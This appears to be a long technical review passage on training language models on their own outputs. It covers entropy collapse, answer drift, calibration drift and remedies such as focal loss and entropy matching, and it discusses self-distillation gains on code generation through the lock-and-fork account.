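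In the two-answer model from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a step size of 0.5, repeating a draw lowers entropy more on average than using a fresh one. Two steps on two fresh draws lower the entropy from 0.611 nats to an average of 0.578. If training instead repeats the first draw, the average falls to 0.552, and the probability of the favoured answer ends at 0.80 if that answer was drawn or 0.40 if it was not.

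The favourite's average probability falls slightly, to 0.68, when training repeats the draw. Repetition makes the model more certain here by moving it further towards whichever answer it drew, even if that answer isn't the favourite.

For small steps, k passes over one answer act roughly like one step that is k times larger. The noise effect grows with the square of the step size, so k passes multiply it by about k², while k fresh draws multiply it by only k. The effect still changes direction at a probability of about 0.82, so a few small repeated steps can make a very confident model less certain on average.

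| Passes over one sampled answer | Average entropy, starting from 0.70 | Average entropy, starting from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.611 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.204 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 0.192 |

When the favourite answer starts with a probability of 0.95, the rise in entropy comes from the occasional draw of the rare answer. Two training passes over that draw lower the favourite's probability to 0.75. Further passes make the rare answer the favourite, and entropy starts to fall. If training continues until the model fits the single drawn answer completely, entropy reaches zero whichever answer it drew.

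Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the fall in entropy in their five-round experiment to fitting each answer twice. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, comparing runs that differed in how often they reused each batch of answers. With two or four passes, entropy fell very low within a few training steps, and test results no longer improved consistently. With one pass, entropy declined gradually and the final results were better, although progress was slower at first.

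The Skywork team also divided each batch of answers into smaller pieces and trained on each piece once. The model changed with each update, so the later pieces came from an older version of it, and entropy again fell quickly. Entropy did not collapse early when the model wrote new answers for each small batch, which suggests that the outdated answers, rather than the small batches, caused the collapse.

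These runs rewarded correct answers, so they can't show how much entropy repetition alone would remove in raw self-training. The finding about outdated answers is even harder to apply there, because without rewards, training on outdated answers for the first time moves the model, on average, back toward the earlier version that generated them.

### Refitting to a small number of answers

Training a model on several different answers to a question does not make it certain of one. If the model samples ten answers, seven of one kind and three of another, and training fits them completely, the new probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. But another sample of ten might split six to four or nine to one. Each round samples from the model trained in the previous round, so these chance differences accumulate.

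In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), Seddik, Chen and colleagues calculate how fast this happens when each round replaces the model's distribution with the frequencies in n sampled answers. They track S, the probability that two independent draws from the model give the same answer. The rule for 1 − S, the chance that two draws differ, follows from a short argument:

1. After refitting, a draw from the model amounts to picking one of the n sampled answers at random.
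2. Two draws pick the very same sample with probability 1/n, and then they agree.
3. Otherwise they pick two separate samples, which differ with the old probability, 1 − S.

Each round therefore multiplies the chance of a difference by 1 − 1/n. That chance halves in about 69 rounds when n = 100 and in about five when n = 8. When n = 1, variety disappears in the first round, as it does when training fits a single answer completely.

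Under this drift, an answer's expected share of the next sample equals its current share, so its average probability stays the same in every round. The process eventually ends with one answer at probability 1, so each answer's chance of being that one equals its starting share.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 questions. At the start, a single sample per question gives about 700 correct answers. After drift has left only one answer per question, the model always answers about 700 questions correctly and the other 300 incorrectly. Expected accuracy, or pass@1, is unchanged, but the model is now completely confident in every answer. Ten samples per question would originally have included a correct answer for almost every question, but now they do so for only about 700.

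Low-temperature sampling, by contrast, would make the 0.7 answer certain on all 1,000 questions over many rounds, raising accuracy to 100%, or lowering it to zero if the correct answer had started at 0.3. With drift alone, the likelier answer becomes certain more often than the other, but on average the model does not sharpen as defined here.

Suppose two answers start with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and each round uses n = 100 samples. Under the bounds proved by Seddik and colleagues, one answer reaches probability 1 after an average of between about 84 and 4,159 rounds. Their simulations were closer to the lower bound. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift, and their standard approximation, 2n times the starting entropy, gives about 122 rounds.

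Rare answers disappear much sooner than common ones. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that an answer with c copies in the original sample has at least a 1 − e^(−c/k) chance of surviving k rounds. For ten rounds, that chance is at least 18% for an answer with two copies and at least 86% for one with twenty. They conclude that frequent words and phrases could survive a very large number of rounds if training stays close to an ideal fit.

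Keeping the old data also limits drift. Marchi and colleagues find that when new samples are added to the existing data and sampling is exact, the total drift stays finite and is smaller for a larger initial dataset. This result also requires the model's fitting errors to average to zero, since even a small consistent error could add up over time.

These calculations all treat each question separately. A network shares its parameters across thousands of questions and rarely fits every answer completely, so training on one sample per question does not make it certain of its answers after one round. The formulas explain the direction and causes of drift better than they predict its speed in a real model.

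They also assume that the sampled answers are independent, but a software setting can make them dependent. To choose a token, vLLM gives every token in the vocabulary a random number and picks the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number. This produces exact samples for a fixed model. But if a developer sets one random seed for a whole batch, every prompt receives the same sequence of random numbers. A token that gets a very small number at the fifth step, for example, will then appear in that position in many unrelated answers.

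*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested what this does to self-training. Liu and Han had StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, continue passages from Wikipedia, and in each round they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of the continuations. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were distinct after three rounds. This share started at 0.98 or higher in every run.

| | Same random numbers every round | New random numbers every round |
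|---|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Separate for each prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The large loss of variety required random numbers that were both shared across prompts and repeated in every round. Training raised the probability of the tokens that had been sampled, and the same random numbers then selected those tokens more often. By the third round, one phrase appeared in at least 99% of the samples. Both these runs and the comparison runs used top-p 0.95, so truncation alone can't account for the difference. Giving each prompt its own seed prevented the loss. The effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. Liu and Han measured variety of wording here, not confidence in an answer.

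## Confidence rises while accuracy barely moves

A model that trains on its own answers for several rounds can become more certain without getting more answers right. Sumit and colleagues measured certainty and accuracy in their five-round experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. This was raw self-training, since nothing checked the model's answers to the 3,000 trivia questions. They ran the standard loop with three random seeds, using truncated samples and two passes over each answer.

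The model answered 600 separate questions from Global-MMLU, a collection of exam-style multiple-choice questions. Its confidence was measured from the probabilities it gave to the four option letters, after correcting for any general tendency to favour one letter. Over the five rounds, accuracy fell from 0.573 to 0.567, a difference of about four questions. AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, fell from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise.

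### Measuring drift from a calibrated start

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Before any self-training, the model's average confidence was 0.963, but its accuracy was only 0.573. Its ECE was 0.391, nearly all of it from overconfidence.

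Raw ECE is a poor guide for a model like this. Average confidence could rise by at most 0.037, so further overconfidence could barely raise ECE, but almost any drop in confidence would look like an improvement. If the model reported 80% confidence on every question, its ECE would fall to 0.227, even though its confidence would no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the starting model first. They divided its logits by a temperature chosen using the correct answers to half of the test questions. The best value averaged 10.5 and brought ECE on the other half down to 0.074. After the fifth round, they applied the same temperature and subtracted accuracy from average confidence. They call the result calibration drift, which is positive if the model has become overconfident and negative if underconfident.

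Dividing the logits by a constant makes the change in confidence visible. Suppose the model gives one option a probability of 0.999999 and splits the rest evenly among the other three. If training then doubles the gaps between the logits, that probability rises by less than 0.000001. When the logits are divided by 10.5, the same training raises it from 0.58 to 0.85.

The average drift over the three seeds was +0.049, while raw ECE rose by only 0.015. A new temperature can correct a general rise in confidence like this one because it scales every answer's logits by the same factor, but it generally can't repair a model that has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. That is the practical reason for measuring overall confidence and discrimination separately.

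Discrimination did get worse among the answers the model was most sure of. In the most confident fifth (120 questions), accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, or from 104 correct answers to an average of 96. AUROC can miss this because it gives every pair of right and wrong answers the same weight. For example, if four answers are ranked from most to least confident, the orders "right, wrong, wrong, right" and "wrong, right, right, wrong" both have an AUROC of 0.5, even though the most confident answer is wrong in the second. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, is 0.75 for the first order and 0.58 for the second. In the experiment, average precision fell from 0.782 to 0.741, more than chance would explain in each of the three seeds.

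The study originally tested a different idea, that calibration worsens in an earlier round than accuracy does. One seed supported this and the other two were inconclusive. The researchers arrived at the split between overall confidence and discrimination only after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation on other questions and models.

### Entropy and confidence do not move together

The entropy of the model's answers fell much more clearly, from 0.293 nats per token in the first round to 0.117 in the fifth. To find the cause, Sumit and colleagues removed truncation and repeated passes, separately and together.

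| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Calibration drift | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 (standard) | 79.5% | +0.049 | 3 |
| Two passes, exact samples | 85.6% | +0.026 | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p 0.95 | 88.1% | −0.003 | 3 |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 94.4% | −0.017 | 3 |
| One pass, exact samples | 100.3% | −0.073 | 1 |

Two passes over half the answers take as many gradient steps as one pass over all of them, but they left the model with lower entropy. Repetition therefore lowers entropy by more than the amount of training explains. The evidence that repetition also causes the drift in confidence on the test questions is weaker, because halving the data removed that drift at least as well as dropping the second pass did. The drift may come largely from the amount of training.

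The difference between entropy and confidence is even clearer in the one run that made a single pass over exact samples. Its entropy stayed flat, but its confidence fell by more than it rose in the standard loop. Sumit and colleagues suggest that two effects compete. Training on tokens the model already predicts with near certainty raises confidence, while giving more training weight to tokens it is unsure of lowers it. This explanation fits all their runs, but they did not test it directly.

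Lower entropy in generated text doesn't necessarily mean a model is overconfident. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of models' own text with their loss on human-written text. The two should match if a model is well calibrated. In base models, which have only been pretrained, entropy was too high and grew as the text got longer. On ordinary prose, models with 70 billion parameters were hardly better calibrated than small ones. Lowering entropy somewhat would bring such a model closer to the right level, but truncation and instruction tuning did this only by increasing the loss on human text.

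Ordinary training moves a model's confidence towards its accuracy, but nothing in raw self-training does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect in ordinary training. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss on the true answers by lowering its confidence, and if that change is easy to learn, training should produce it. When the targets are the model's own answers, its mistakes count as correct predictions, so the loss no longer penalises overconfidence.

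### What each remedy changes

Sumit and colleagues tried several changes to the training loop, most of which other researchers had proposed to prevent collapse. In the table below, "fixed temperature" means the temperature chosen for the starting model. Entropy matching, which the next subsection describes, updates this temperature. Every row after the first is an average over three seeds.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy of most confident fifth | Calibration drift | ECE, fixed temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
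|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.711 | 0.867 | | 0.074 | |
| Standard loop | 0.704 | 0.800 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | 0.727 | 0.844 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.831 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | 0.831 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | 0.908 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | 0.883 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
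| Half reference answers | 0.720 | 0.881 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

A single pass, an entropy bonus and truncated cross-entropy all kept overall confidence close to its calibrated level. The entropy bonus adds a penalty for concentrated distributions to the loss. Truncated cross-entropy sets the loss to zero on any token whose probability exceeds a threshold, here 0.9. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to delay collapse and evaluated it by knowledge and benchmark scores.

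This counteracts sharpening, as the weighting formula for a gradient step shows. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.92, training now skips the update when the model draws that token but still updates the model when it draws another. With exact samples and step size η, the most likely token's logit falls by about 0.07η on average. If top-p truncation makes the model pick that token every time, the rule cancels every update, so repeated training can't raise the token's probability further.

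None of these three remedies raised AUROC by more than the variation between seeds. A single pass did preserve the top of the ranking, keeping average precision nearly unchanged at 0.781.

Focal loss improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. It multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, a token with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and one with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, so training concentrates on uncertain tokens. But accurate probabilities no longer minimize the loss. If one of two answers is correct 80% of the time, focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of about 0.63, whereas ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at 0.80.

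Training on two exact samples per question raised AUROC by the same amount, with less underconfidence. Two samples agree more often when the model is more confident, so together they carry some information about its uncertainty that a single sample can't. Four samples made the model even more underconfident, with a drift of −0.129 in one seed.

The gains in AUROC over the standard loop were about 0.04, and the significance tests were not corrected for the number of comparisons. The gain from focal loss might also come partly from training less. Focal loss beat the run that used half the data by only 0.022, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with three seeds.

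Replacing half of the model's answers with correct reference answers, a standard defence against collapse, ranks best or worst depending on the measure. It also brings in outside information, so it is no longer pure self-training. Among the remedies with three seeds, it lowered raw ECE the most, by 0.072, but had the worst drift when measured from a calibrated start, −0.190. The model had become much less confident, while its test accuracy was 0.569, no better than before.

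Selecting answers by the model's own confidence had the opposite effect. In a run with one seed, training on the more confident half of the answers produced a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half.

### Recalibrating without new correct answers

Since most of the damage is a general shift in confidence, a new temperature in each round should repair it. Finding one normally takes a set of questions with known answers. Sumit and colleagues avoided this with entropy matching, which works as follows:

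1. Calibrate the starting model once, using known answers.
2. Record the average entropy of its predictions on the test questions.
3. After each round, choose the temperature that brings the new model's average entropy back to that value.

Only the first step needs correct answers. Entropy matching gave an ECE within 0.010 of that from refitting the temperature on correct answers every round, except with label smoothing, which mixes some probability for other tokens into each target. In that case, entropy matching gave 0.102 and refitting gave 0.081, but the run had a single seed.

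Entropy matching also works with focal loss, whose main fault was underconfidence. It lowered ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, about the same as the standard loop's, while AUROC stayed higher than the standard loop's, at 0.750 against 0.699. These AUROC values differ slightly from those in the table because rescaling can reorder confidences across questions with more than two options.

The researchers repeated the recalibration test, but not the comparison of remedies, on an 8-billion-parameter model. After the standard loop, switching from the old temperature to entropy matching lowered ECE from 0.086 to 0.080 in one seed and from 0.088 to 0.073 in the other. After training on reference answers alone, the same switch lowered it from 0.247 to 0.057.

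The method assumes that the model should be as uncertain after training as before. That held here because accuracy hardly changed. If training made a model much more accurate, restoring its old entropy could leave it underconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, which inspired entropy matching. They adjusted the temperature of instruction-tuned models to match the confidence of the original pre-trained versions, and this made the tuned models underconfident. When the two versions chose different answers, the pre-trained model's confidence applied to its own answer, which was less often correct than the tuned model's.

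Luo and colleagues solved this by using only the questions on which both versions agreed. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, an open Google model, ECE on a broad exam benchmark fell from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% from a temperature fitted with correct answers. The same filter might help entropy matching when self-training has changed many of a model's answers, but Sumit and colleagues did not test it.

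### Overconfidence when models revise their answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had earlier found growing overconfidence in a different form of self-improvement. In most of their experiments, the model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer and revised it over several rounds, without any change to its parameters. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using exam questions in 57 subjects.

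Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were less reliable in the fifth round than in the first. Accuracy changed more than in Sumit and colleagues' experiment. With simple prompts, the Llama-2 model became less accurate, while the reasoning model dipped early, then recovered and improved. The researchers did not separately measure how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones, so part of the rise in ECE could come from falling accuracy or worse ranking.

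They also fine-tuned both models. The Llama-2 model became more accurate and better calibrated than with simple prompting alone, but the reasoning model had its lowest accuracy and one of its highest ECEs. The training data came from another group's work on self-correction, so these runs can't show what happens when a model trains on its own raw answers.

Fitting a temperature once, after several rounds of revision, gave the lowest ECE. Fitting it only at the start left ECE high, which agrees with the finding that a fitted temperature goes out of date. The abstract describes recalibration in every round as the most effective option, but the reported results and the conclusion support recalibrating at the end.

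### Larger models and open-ended answers

Sumit and colleagues studied a model that was already overconfident, as models typically are after instruction tuning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions before and after that stage. ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24 for Qwen3-4B, from 0.04 to 0.14 for Qwen3-30B, and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Within a model family, ECE rose less for larger models, but it rose for all of them. A base model would start self-training much better calibrated, and its calibration could drift differently.

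Measured confidence also depends on how researchers ask about it. The tuned models rated their confidence in an answer 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on the method, when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. Measuring confidence by the probability of an option letter doesn't capture this effect.

Open-ended answers need another measure of confidence, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made little difference. In one family of models, fine-tuning with cross-entropy preserved most of this calibration, while training on preferences between answers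 did not. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) applies a similar measure to five commercial models and finds it more reliable than asking them to state their confidence.

Stated confidence can also become much less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones while expected calibration error (ECE) barely changes. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a form of self-distillation in which one copy of the model sees a worked demonstration and a second copy learns to imitate the first without seeing the demonstration. On a test of using software tools, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64.7% to 67.6% and its average stated confidence from 0.971 to 0.996. ECE only fell from 0.324 to 0.321. But the chance that a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from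 0.396 to 0.085, mostly because nearly every answer now had the same confidence.

Stated confidence stayed close to 1 across model sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so scale alone did not prevent saturation. The researchers attribute this overconfidence to the outside information in the demonstrations, because the model learns to sound as certain as a copy that has seen the solution. Raw self-training lacks this source of certainty. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports a related effect in mathematics, where self-distillation can make a model express less doubt as it reasons.

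Self-generated data can also improve both calibration and discrimination if it trains the confidence statement directly. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026; an unrelated group despite the names) sampled 32 responses to each question and rewarded the model for giving the most common answer. They also rewarded it for stating a confidence close to the share of responses that agreed with its answer. If 20 of the 32 responses gave one answer and 8 gave another, the confidence targets for those answers would be 0.625 and 0.25. They updated the shares slowly between rounds to keep the model from raising its own targets as it became more consistent.

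They compared this with a simpler method that set the target to 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and HotpotQA, a set of open-ended factual questions.

| Test | Confidence target | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 or 0 | 26.7% | 0.595 | 0.574 |
| AIME 2024 | Share of responses | 28.3% | 0.065 | 0.856 |
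| HotpotQA | 1 or 0 | 11.0% | 0.853 | 0.554 |
| HotpotQA | Share of responses | 10.5% | 0.244 | 0.744 |

On HotpotQA the two methods were about equally accurate, so the better calibration and ranking did not come from knowing more answers. Disagreement among the model's 32 responses already indicated which answers were likely to be wrong, and training made that information available in a single response. This works only to the extent that answers the model gives more consistently are more likely to be correct, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 32 times would learn to state it with full confidence.

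Training with an outside check can also improve both properties, although the gains are hard to compare because the tests differ. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on data that included its own solutions, keeping only the correct ones, and on judgements of whether its answers were right. Average AUROC over seven benchmarks rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034.

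The direct evidence that confidence drifts while accuracy stays flat comes mainly from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, tested on 600 multiple-choice questions. Sumit and colleagues used their two runs of the standard loop on the 8-billion-parameter model to test recalibration. The other training experiments on larger models and open-ended answers add something to raw self-training, such as a vote, a demonstration or a check on correctness. The drift might be different if the full text of each option were scored instead of its letter. It is also unknown whether focal loss or extra samples would improve discrimination in a larger model, or in one that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

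## When training on raw outputs improves code generation

Raw self-training left accuracy flat on multiple-choice questions, but it has produced large gains on programming problems. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Apple described a method they call simple self-distillation, which trains a model on its own unchecked solutions. They reported that it raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems.

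Each of six models trained on its own solutions to about 10,000 problems, one per problem, with sampling settings that differed between models. Qwen3-30B-Instruct generated its solutions at temperature 1.6, with top-p 0.8 and a top-k of 20, which keeps only the 20 most likely tokens. In the final test, the trained model used temperature 0.9 with the same top-p and top-k, and the original model used the officially recommended temperature of 0.7.

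| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) | pass@5 on hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 0.8 → 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 16.5 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 31.1 → 54.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 45.8 → 53.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 59.7 → 65.8 |
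| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 73.7 → 77.7 |

For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on easy problems and 15.3 on hard ones. On an older set of 374 problems, the model's score rose from 45.8% to 54.3%. The smaller gains are less certain. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, gained 2.1 points, or fewer than three problems out of 131, and only 0.8 points on the older set.

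The instruct models also trained for much longer than the thinking models, at 2,500 steps compared with 300. With 32 sequences per step, and assuming each sequence held one solution, the instruct models made about eight passes over the data and the thinking models about one. Repeated passes also change a model, and the study doesn't separate their effect from that of temperature and truncation.

### One temperature for two kinds of position

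Zhang and colleagues explain the gains in terms of a conflict between two kinds of position in a program, which they call locks and forks. A lock is a position where only one token is right, such as after "if n ==", where the program usually needs one particular value. The model gives that token most of the probability, but many wrong tokens share the rest. At a fork, several tokens are good. A function might begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure, each leading to a different solution.

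A low temperature works well at locks because it suppresses wrong tokens. But it also makes the model take its most probable approach at nearly every fork, and on a hard problem that approach may fail. A high temperature makes the model more likely to try other approaches, but also more likely to produce wrong tokens at locks. Since one temperature normally applies to the whole program, any setting is a compromise.

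In this example, the correct token at a lock has a probability of 0.95, and two wrong tokens have 0.03 and 0.02. At a fork, three good tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.12, and a bad one has 0.08. The last row of the table assumes that training perfectly fits samples drawn at temperature 1.6 with top-p 0.8.

| Model and sampling | Lock: correct token | Fork: three good tokens | Fork: bad token |
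|---|---|---|---|
| Original, T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Original, T = 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.86, 0.10, 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Original, T = 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.46, 0.23, 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Trained, T = 1 | 1.00 | 0.54, 0.27, 0.20 | 0 |

At the lock, a temperature of 1.6 lowers the correct token's probability to 0.83. That still exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.8, so truncation removes both wrong tokens. At the fork, reaching 0.8 takes three tokens, so truncation keeps all the good ones, and the high temperature has made their probabilities more equal.

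Suppose a program has one such fork and ten such locks, and only the third approach solves the problem. The original model succeeds with probability 0.12 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.07, and the trained model with probability 0.20. If instead only the most likely approach works, the probability of success rises from 0.36 to 0.54, because the gain at the locks outweighs the small loss at the fork. But truncation removes unlikely tokens even when they are correct, so if only the fourth token had led to a working solution, training would have eliminated it.

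Experiments in *Let the Data Decide* (2026) support the idea that code needs precision, although they used a different kind of training, in which a model learned from another model's token probabilities. Low-temperature targets gave the best pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, but temperature hardly mattered when the model had 64 or 128 attempts per task. In mathematics, an intermediate temperature was better even with many attempts.

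### The three parts of the loss

The fine-tuning loss contains both effects. At one position, let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation, q the distribution the training samples come from, and p the distribution of the model being trained. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

−ln p(S) + (1 − T) × R(p_S) + T × KL(q ‖ p_S,T)

Here p(S) is the total probability of the surviving tokens, p_S is the model's distribution among them, and p_S,T is that distribution after applying temperature T.

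1. The first term falls as probability moves from the removed tokens to the surviving ones.
2. R is the Rényi entropy, a measure of spread equal to ln(Σ p_S^(1/T)) / (1 − 1/T). When T is above 1, the factor 1 − T is negative, so lowering this term spreads probability more evenly among the surviving tokens. When T is below 1, it concentrates probability.
3. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. This term keeps the model close to the original's relative preferences among the surviving tokens.

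At the example's lock, truncation leaves only one token, so the second and third terms are zero and training can only lower the first, from 0.051 towards 0. At the fork, a perfect fit lowers the first term from 0.083 to 0 and the second from −0.573 to −0.625. The third rises from 0 to 0.020, which limits how close the three tokens' probabilities get to equal. With T = 1 and no truncation, the first two terms are zero and the third starts at its minimum, so the average training step is zero, as it is for any exact samples from the model.

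### Whether decoding alone could do the same

Training improved code generation more than changing the original model's sampling temperature did, which suggests that training does more than build the sampling settings into the model. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and pass@1 varied only between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model beat the best of these by 11.8 points. The margin was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

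The paper gives these margins only for the Qwen models. The comparison would matter most for GPT-OSS-20B, because the original model was tested without truncation and the trained version with truncation. Some of its 5.3-point gain may come from this difference in test settings.

They also prove that standard decoding can't drop a wrong token while keeping a good one ranked below it. Any combination of one temperature, one top-k limit and one top-p limit keeps the most likely tokens down to some rank and raises their probabilities to the same power.

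But a perfectly trained model has the same limitation. In the example, its probabilities match those of the original model sampled at temperature 1.6 with top-p 0.8. Training gives an advantage only when the temperature changes again at test time. Sampling the trained model at temperature 1.5 gives the tokens at the fork probabilities of 0.47, 0.30 and 0.24 and leaves the token at the lock certain. Sampling the original model at 2.4, the product of the two temperatures, with top-p 0.8 gives the same probabilities at the fork but a wrong token at the lock 19% of the time.

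A two-step decoder could avoid this error without training by choosing the surviving tokens at temperature 1.6 and then sampling among them at 2.4. Zhang and colleagues object that this decoder still relies on the original model's ranking, but so does a model that fits its targets perfectly. Their sweep covered only standard one-step decoders, so part of training's advantage could come from truncating in two steps. Any further advantage would have to come from imperfect fitting, for example if changes learned at common positions carry over to others.

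### Training on mostly unusable text

In another test, Qwen3-30B-Instruct wrote its training solutions at temperature 2.0 without truncation. About 62% contained no extractable code, and solutions that began sensibly often turned into a jumble of languages. Training on this text still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. So little of the data was usable that correct programs are an unlikely cause of the gain. A change in the model's token probabilities is more plausible.

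The 48.1% figure is the best of 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, all scored on the same benchmark. Still, 62 of the 100 beat the original model, so the improvement does not depend on one lucky combination. Truncation at test time was important because the training data included so many unlikely tokens. Even with truncation, performance fell below the original model's once the test temperature reached 1.3.

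This result is also hard to explain if we assume that the fine-tuned model fits its training outputs perfectly. Without truncation during training, such a model sampled at temperature 0.9 would be identical to the original sampled at 1.8. Changing the original's temperature should then work equally well, but the original scored no higher than 43.5% at any temperature in the reported sweep.

Truncating the training samples helped further. In a separate set of shorter training runs, the best result with truncation was 49.7%, at a training temperature of 2.0 and a top-k limit of 10, and no run without truncation matched it.

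### Whether this is just sharpening

Simple self-distillation sharpens the model's distribution at locks. At forks, a training temperature above 1 flattens the distribution over the surviving tokens. In the example, the probability of the most likely token falls from 0.60 to 0.54, while that of the third most likely rises from 0.12 to 0.20.

Total entropy can therefore fall while useful variety rises. In the example, total entropy over the two positions falls from 1.32 to 1.01 nats, while entropy among the three good tokens at the fork rises from 0.88 to 1.01 nats. The total falls because it also includes uncertainty about the wrong tokens, which training removes.

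Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the most likely tokens held more of the probability. Yet raising the test temperature let more tokens survive truncation than it did in the original model, and it increased the entropy among them more. These measurements combine many positions, and Zhang and colleagues did not sort positions in real code into locks and forks. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes one way to do so, using the entropy of the three most likely tokens at each position in a reasoning trace.

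All four Qwen models gained more at pass@5 than at pass@1, which the researchers take as evidence that training preserved or increased variety. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because pass@5 can gain more even if the solutions are no more varied. For example, if the chance of solving a problem rises from 0.1 to 0.2, pass@1 gains 10 points and pass@5 gains 26. Still, a model that had settled on one solution per problem would have equal pass@1 and pass@5, whereas the gap for Qwen3-30B-Instruct widened from 11.1 to 16.3 points.

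The gap narrowed in the other two models, from 10.3 to 7.8 points for Llama and from 17.0 to 13.6 for GPT-OSS. Only Llama generated its training data at a temperature below 1, which favours the most likely token at forks as well as at locks. GPT-OSS used a temperature of 1.2 without truncation, so its training settings should not have reduced variety. The truncation added at test time might explain its narrower gap. GPT-OSS's pass@5 on the older problem set fell from 83.4% to 82.1%.

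### Other tests and failures outside code

In an outside test, *UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied simple self-distillation to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a baseline for its own method. The gains on code were much smaller, and performance fell on several other tasks.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 70.8 | 72.4 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 80.5 | 81.1 |
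| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.0 | 33.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 81.9 | 79.9 |
| ToolAlpaca (using software tools) | 61.8 | 55.9 |
| Average | 67.9 | 67.3 |

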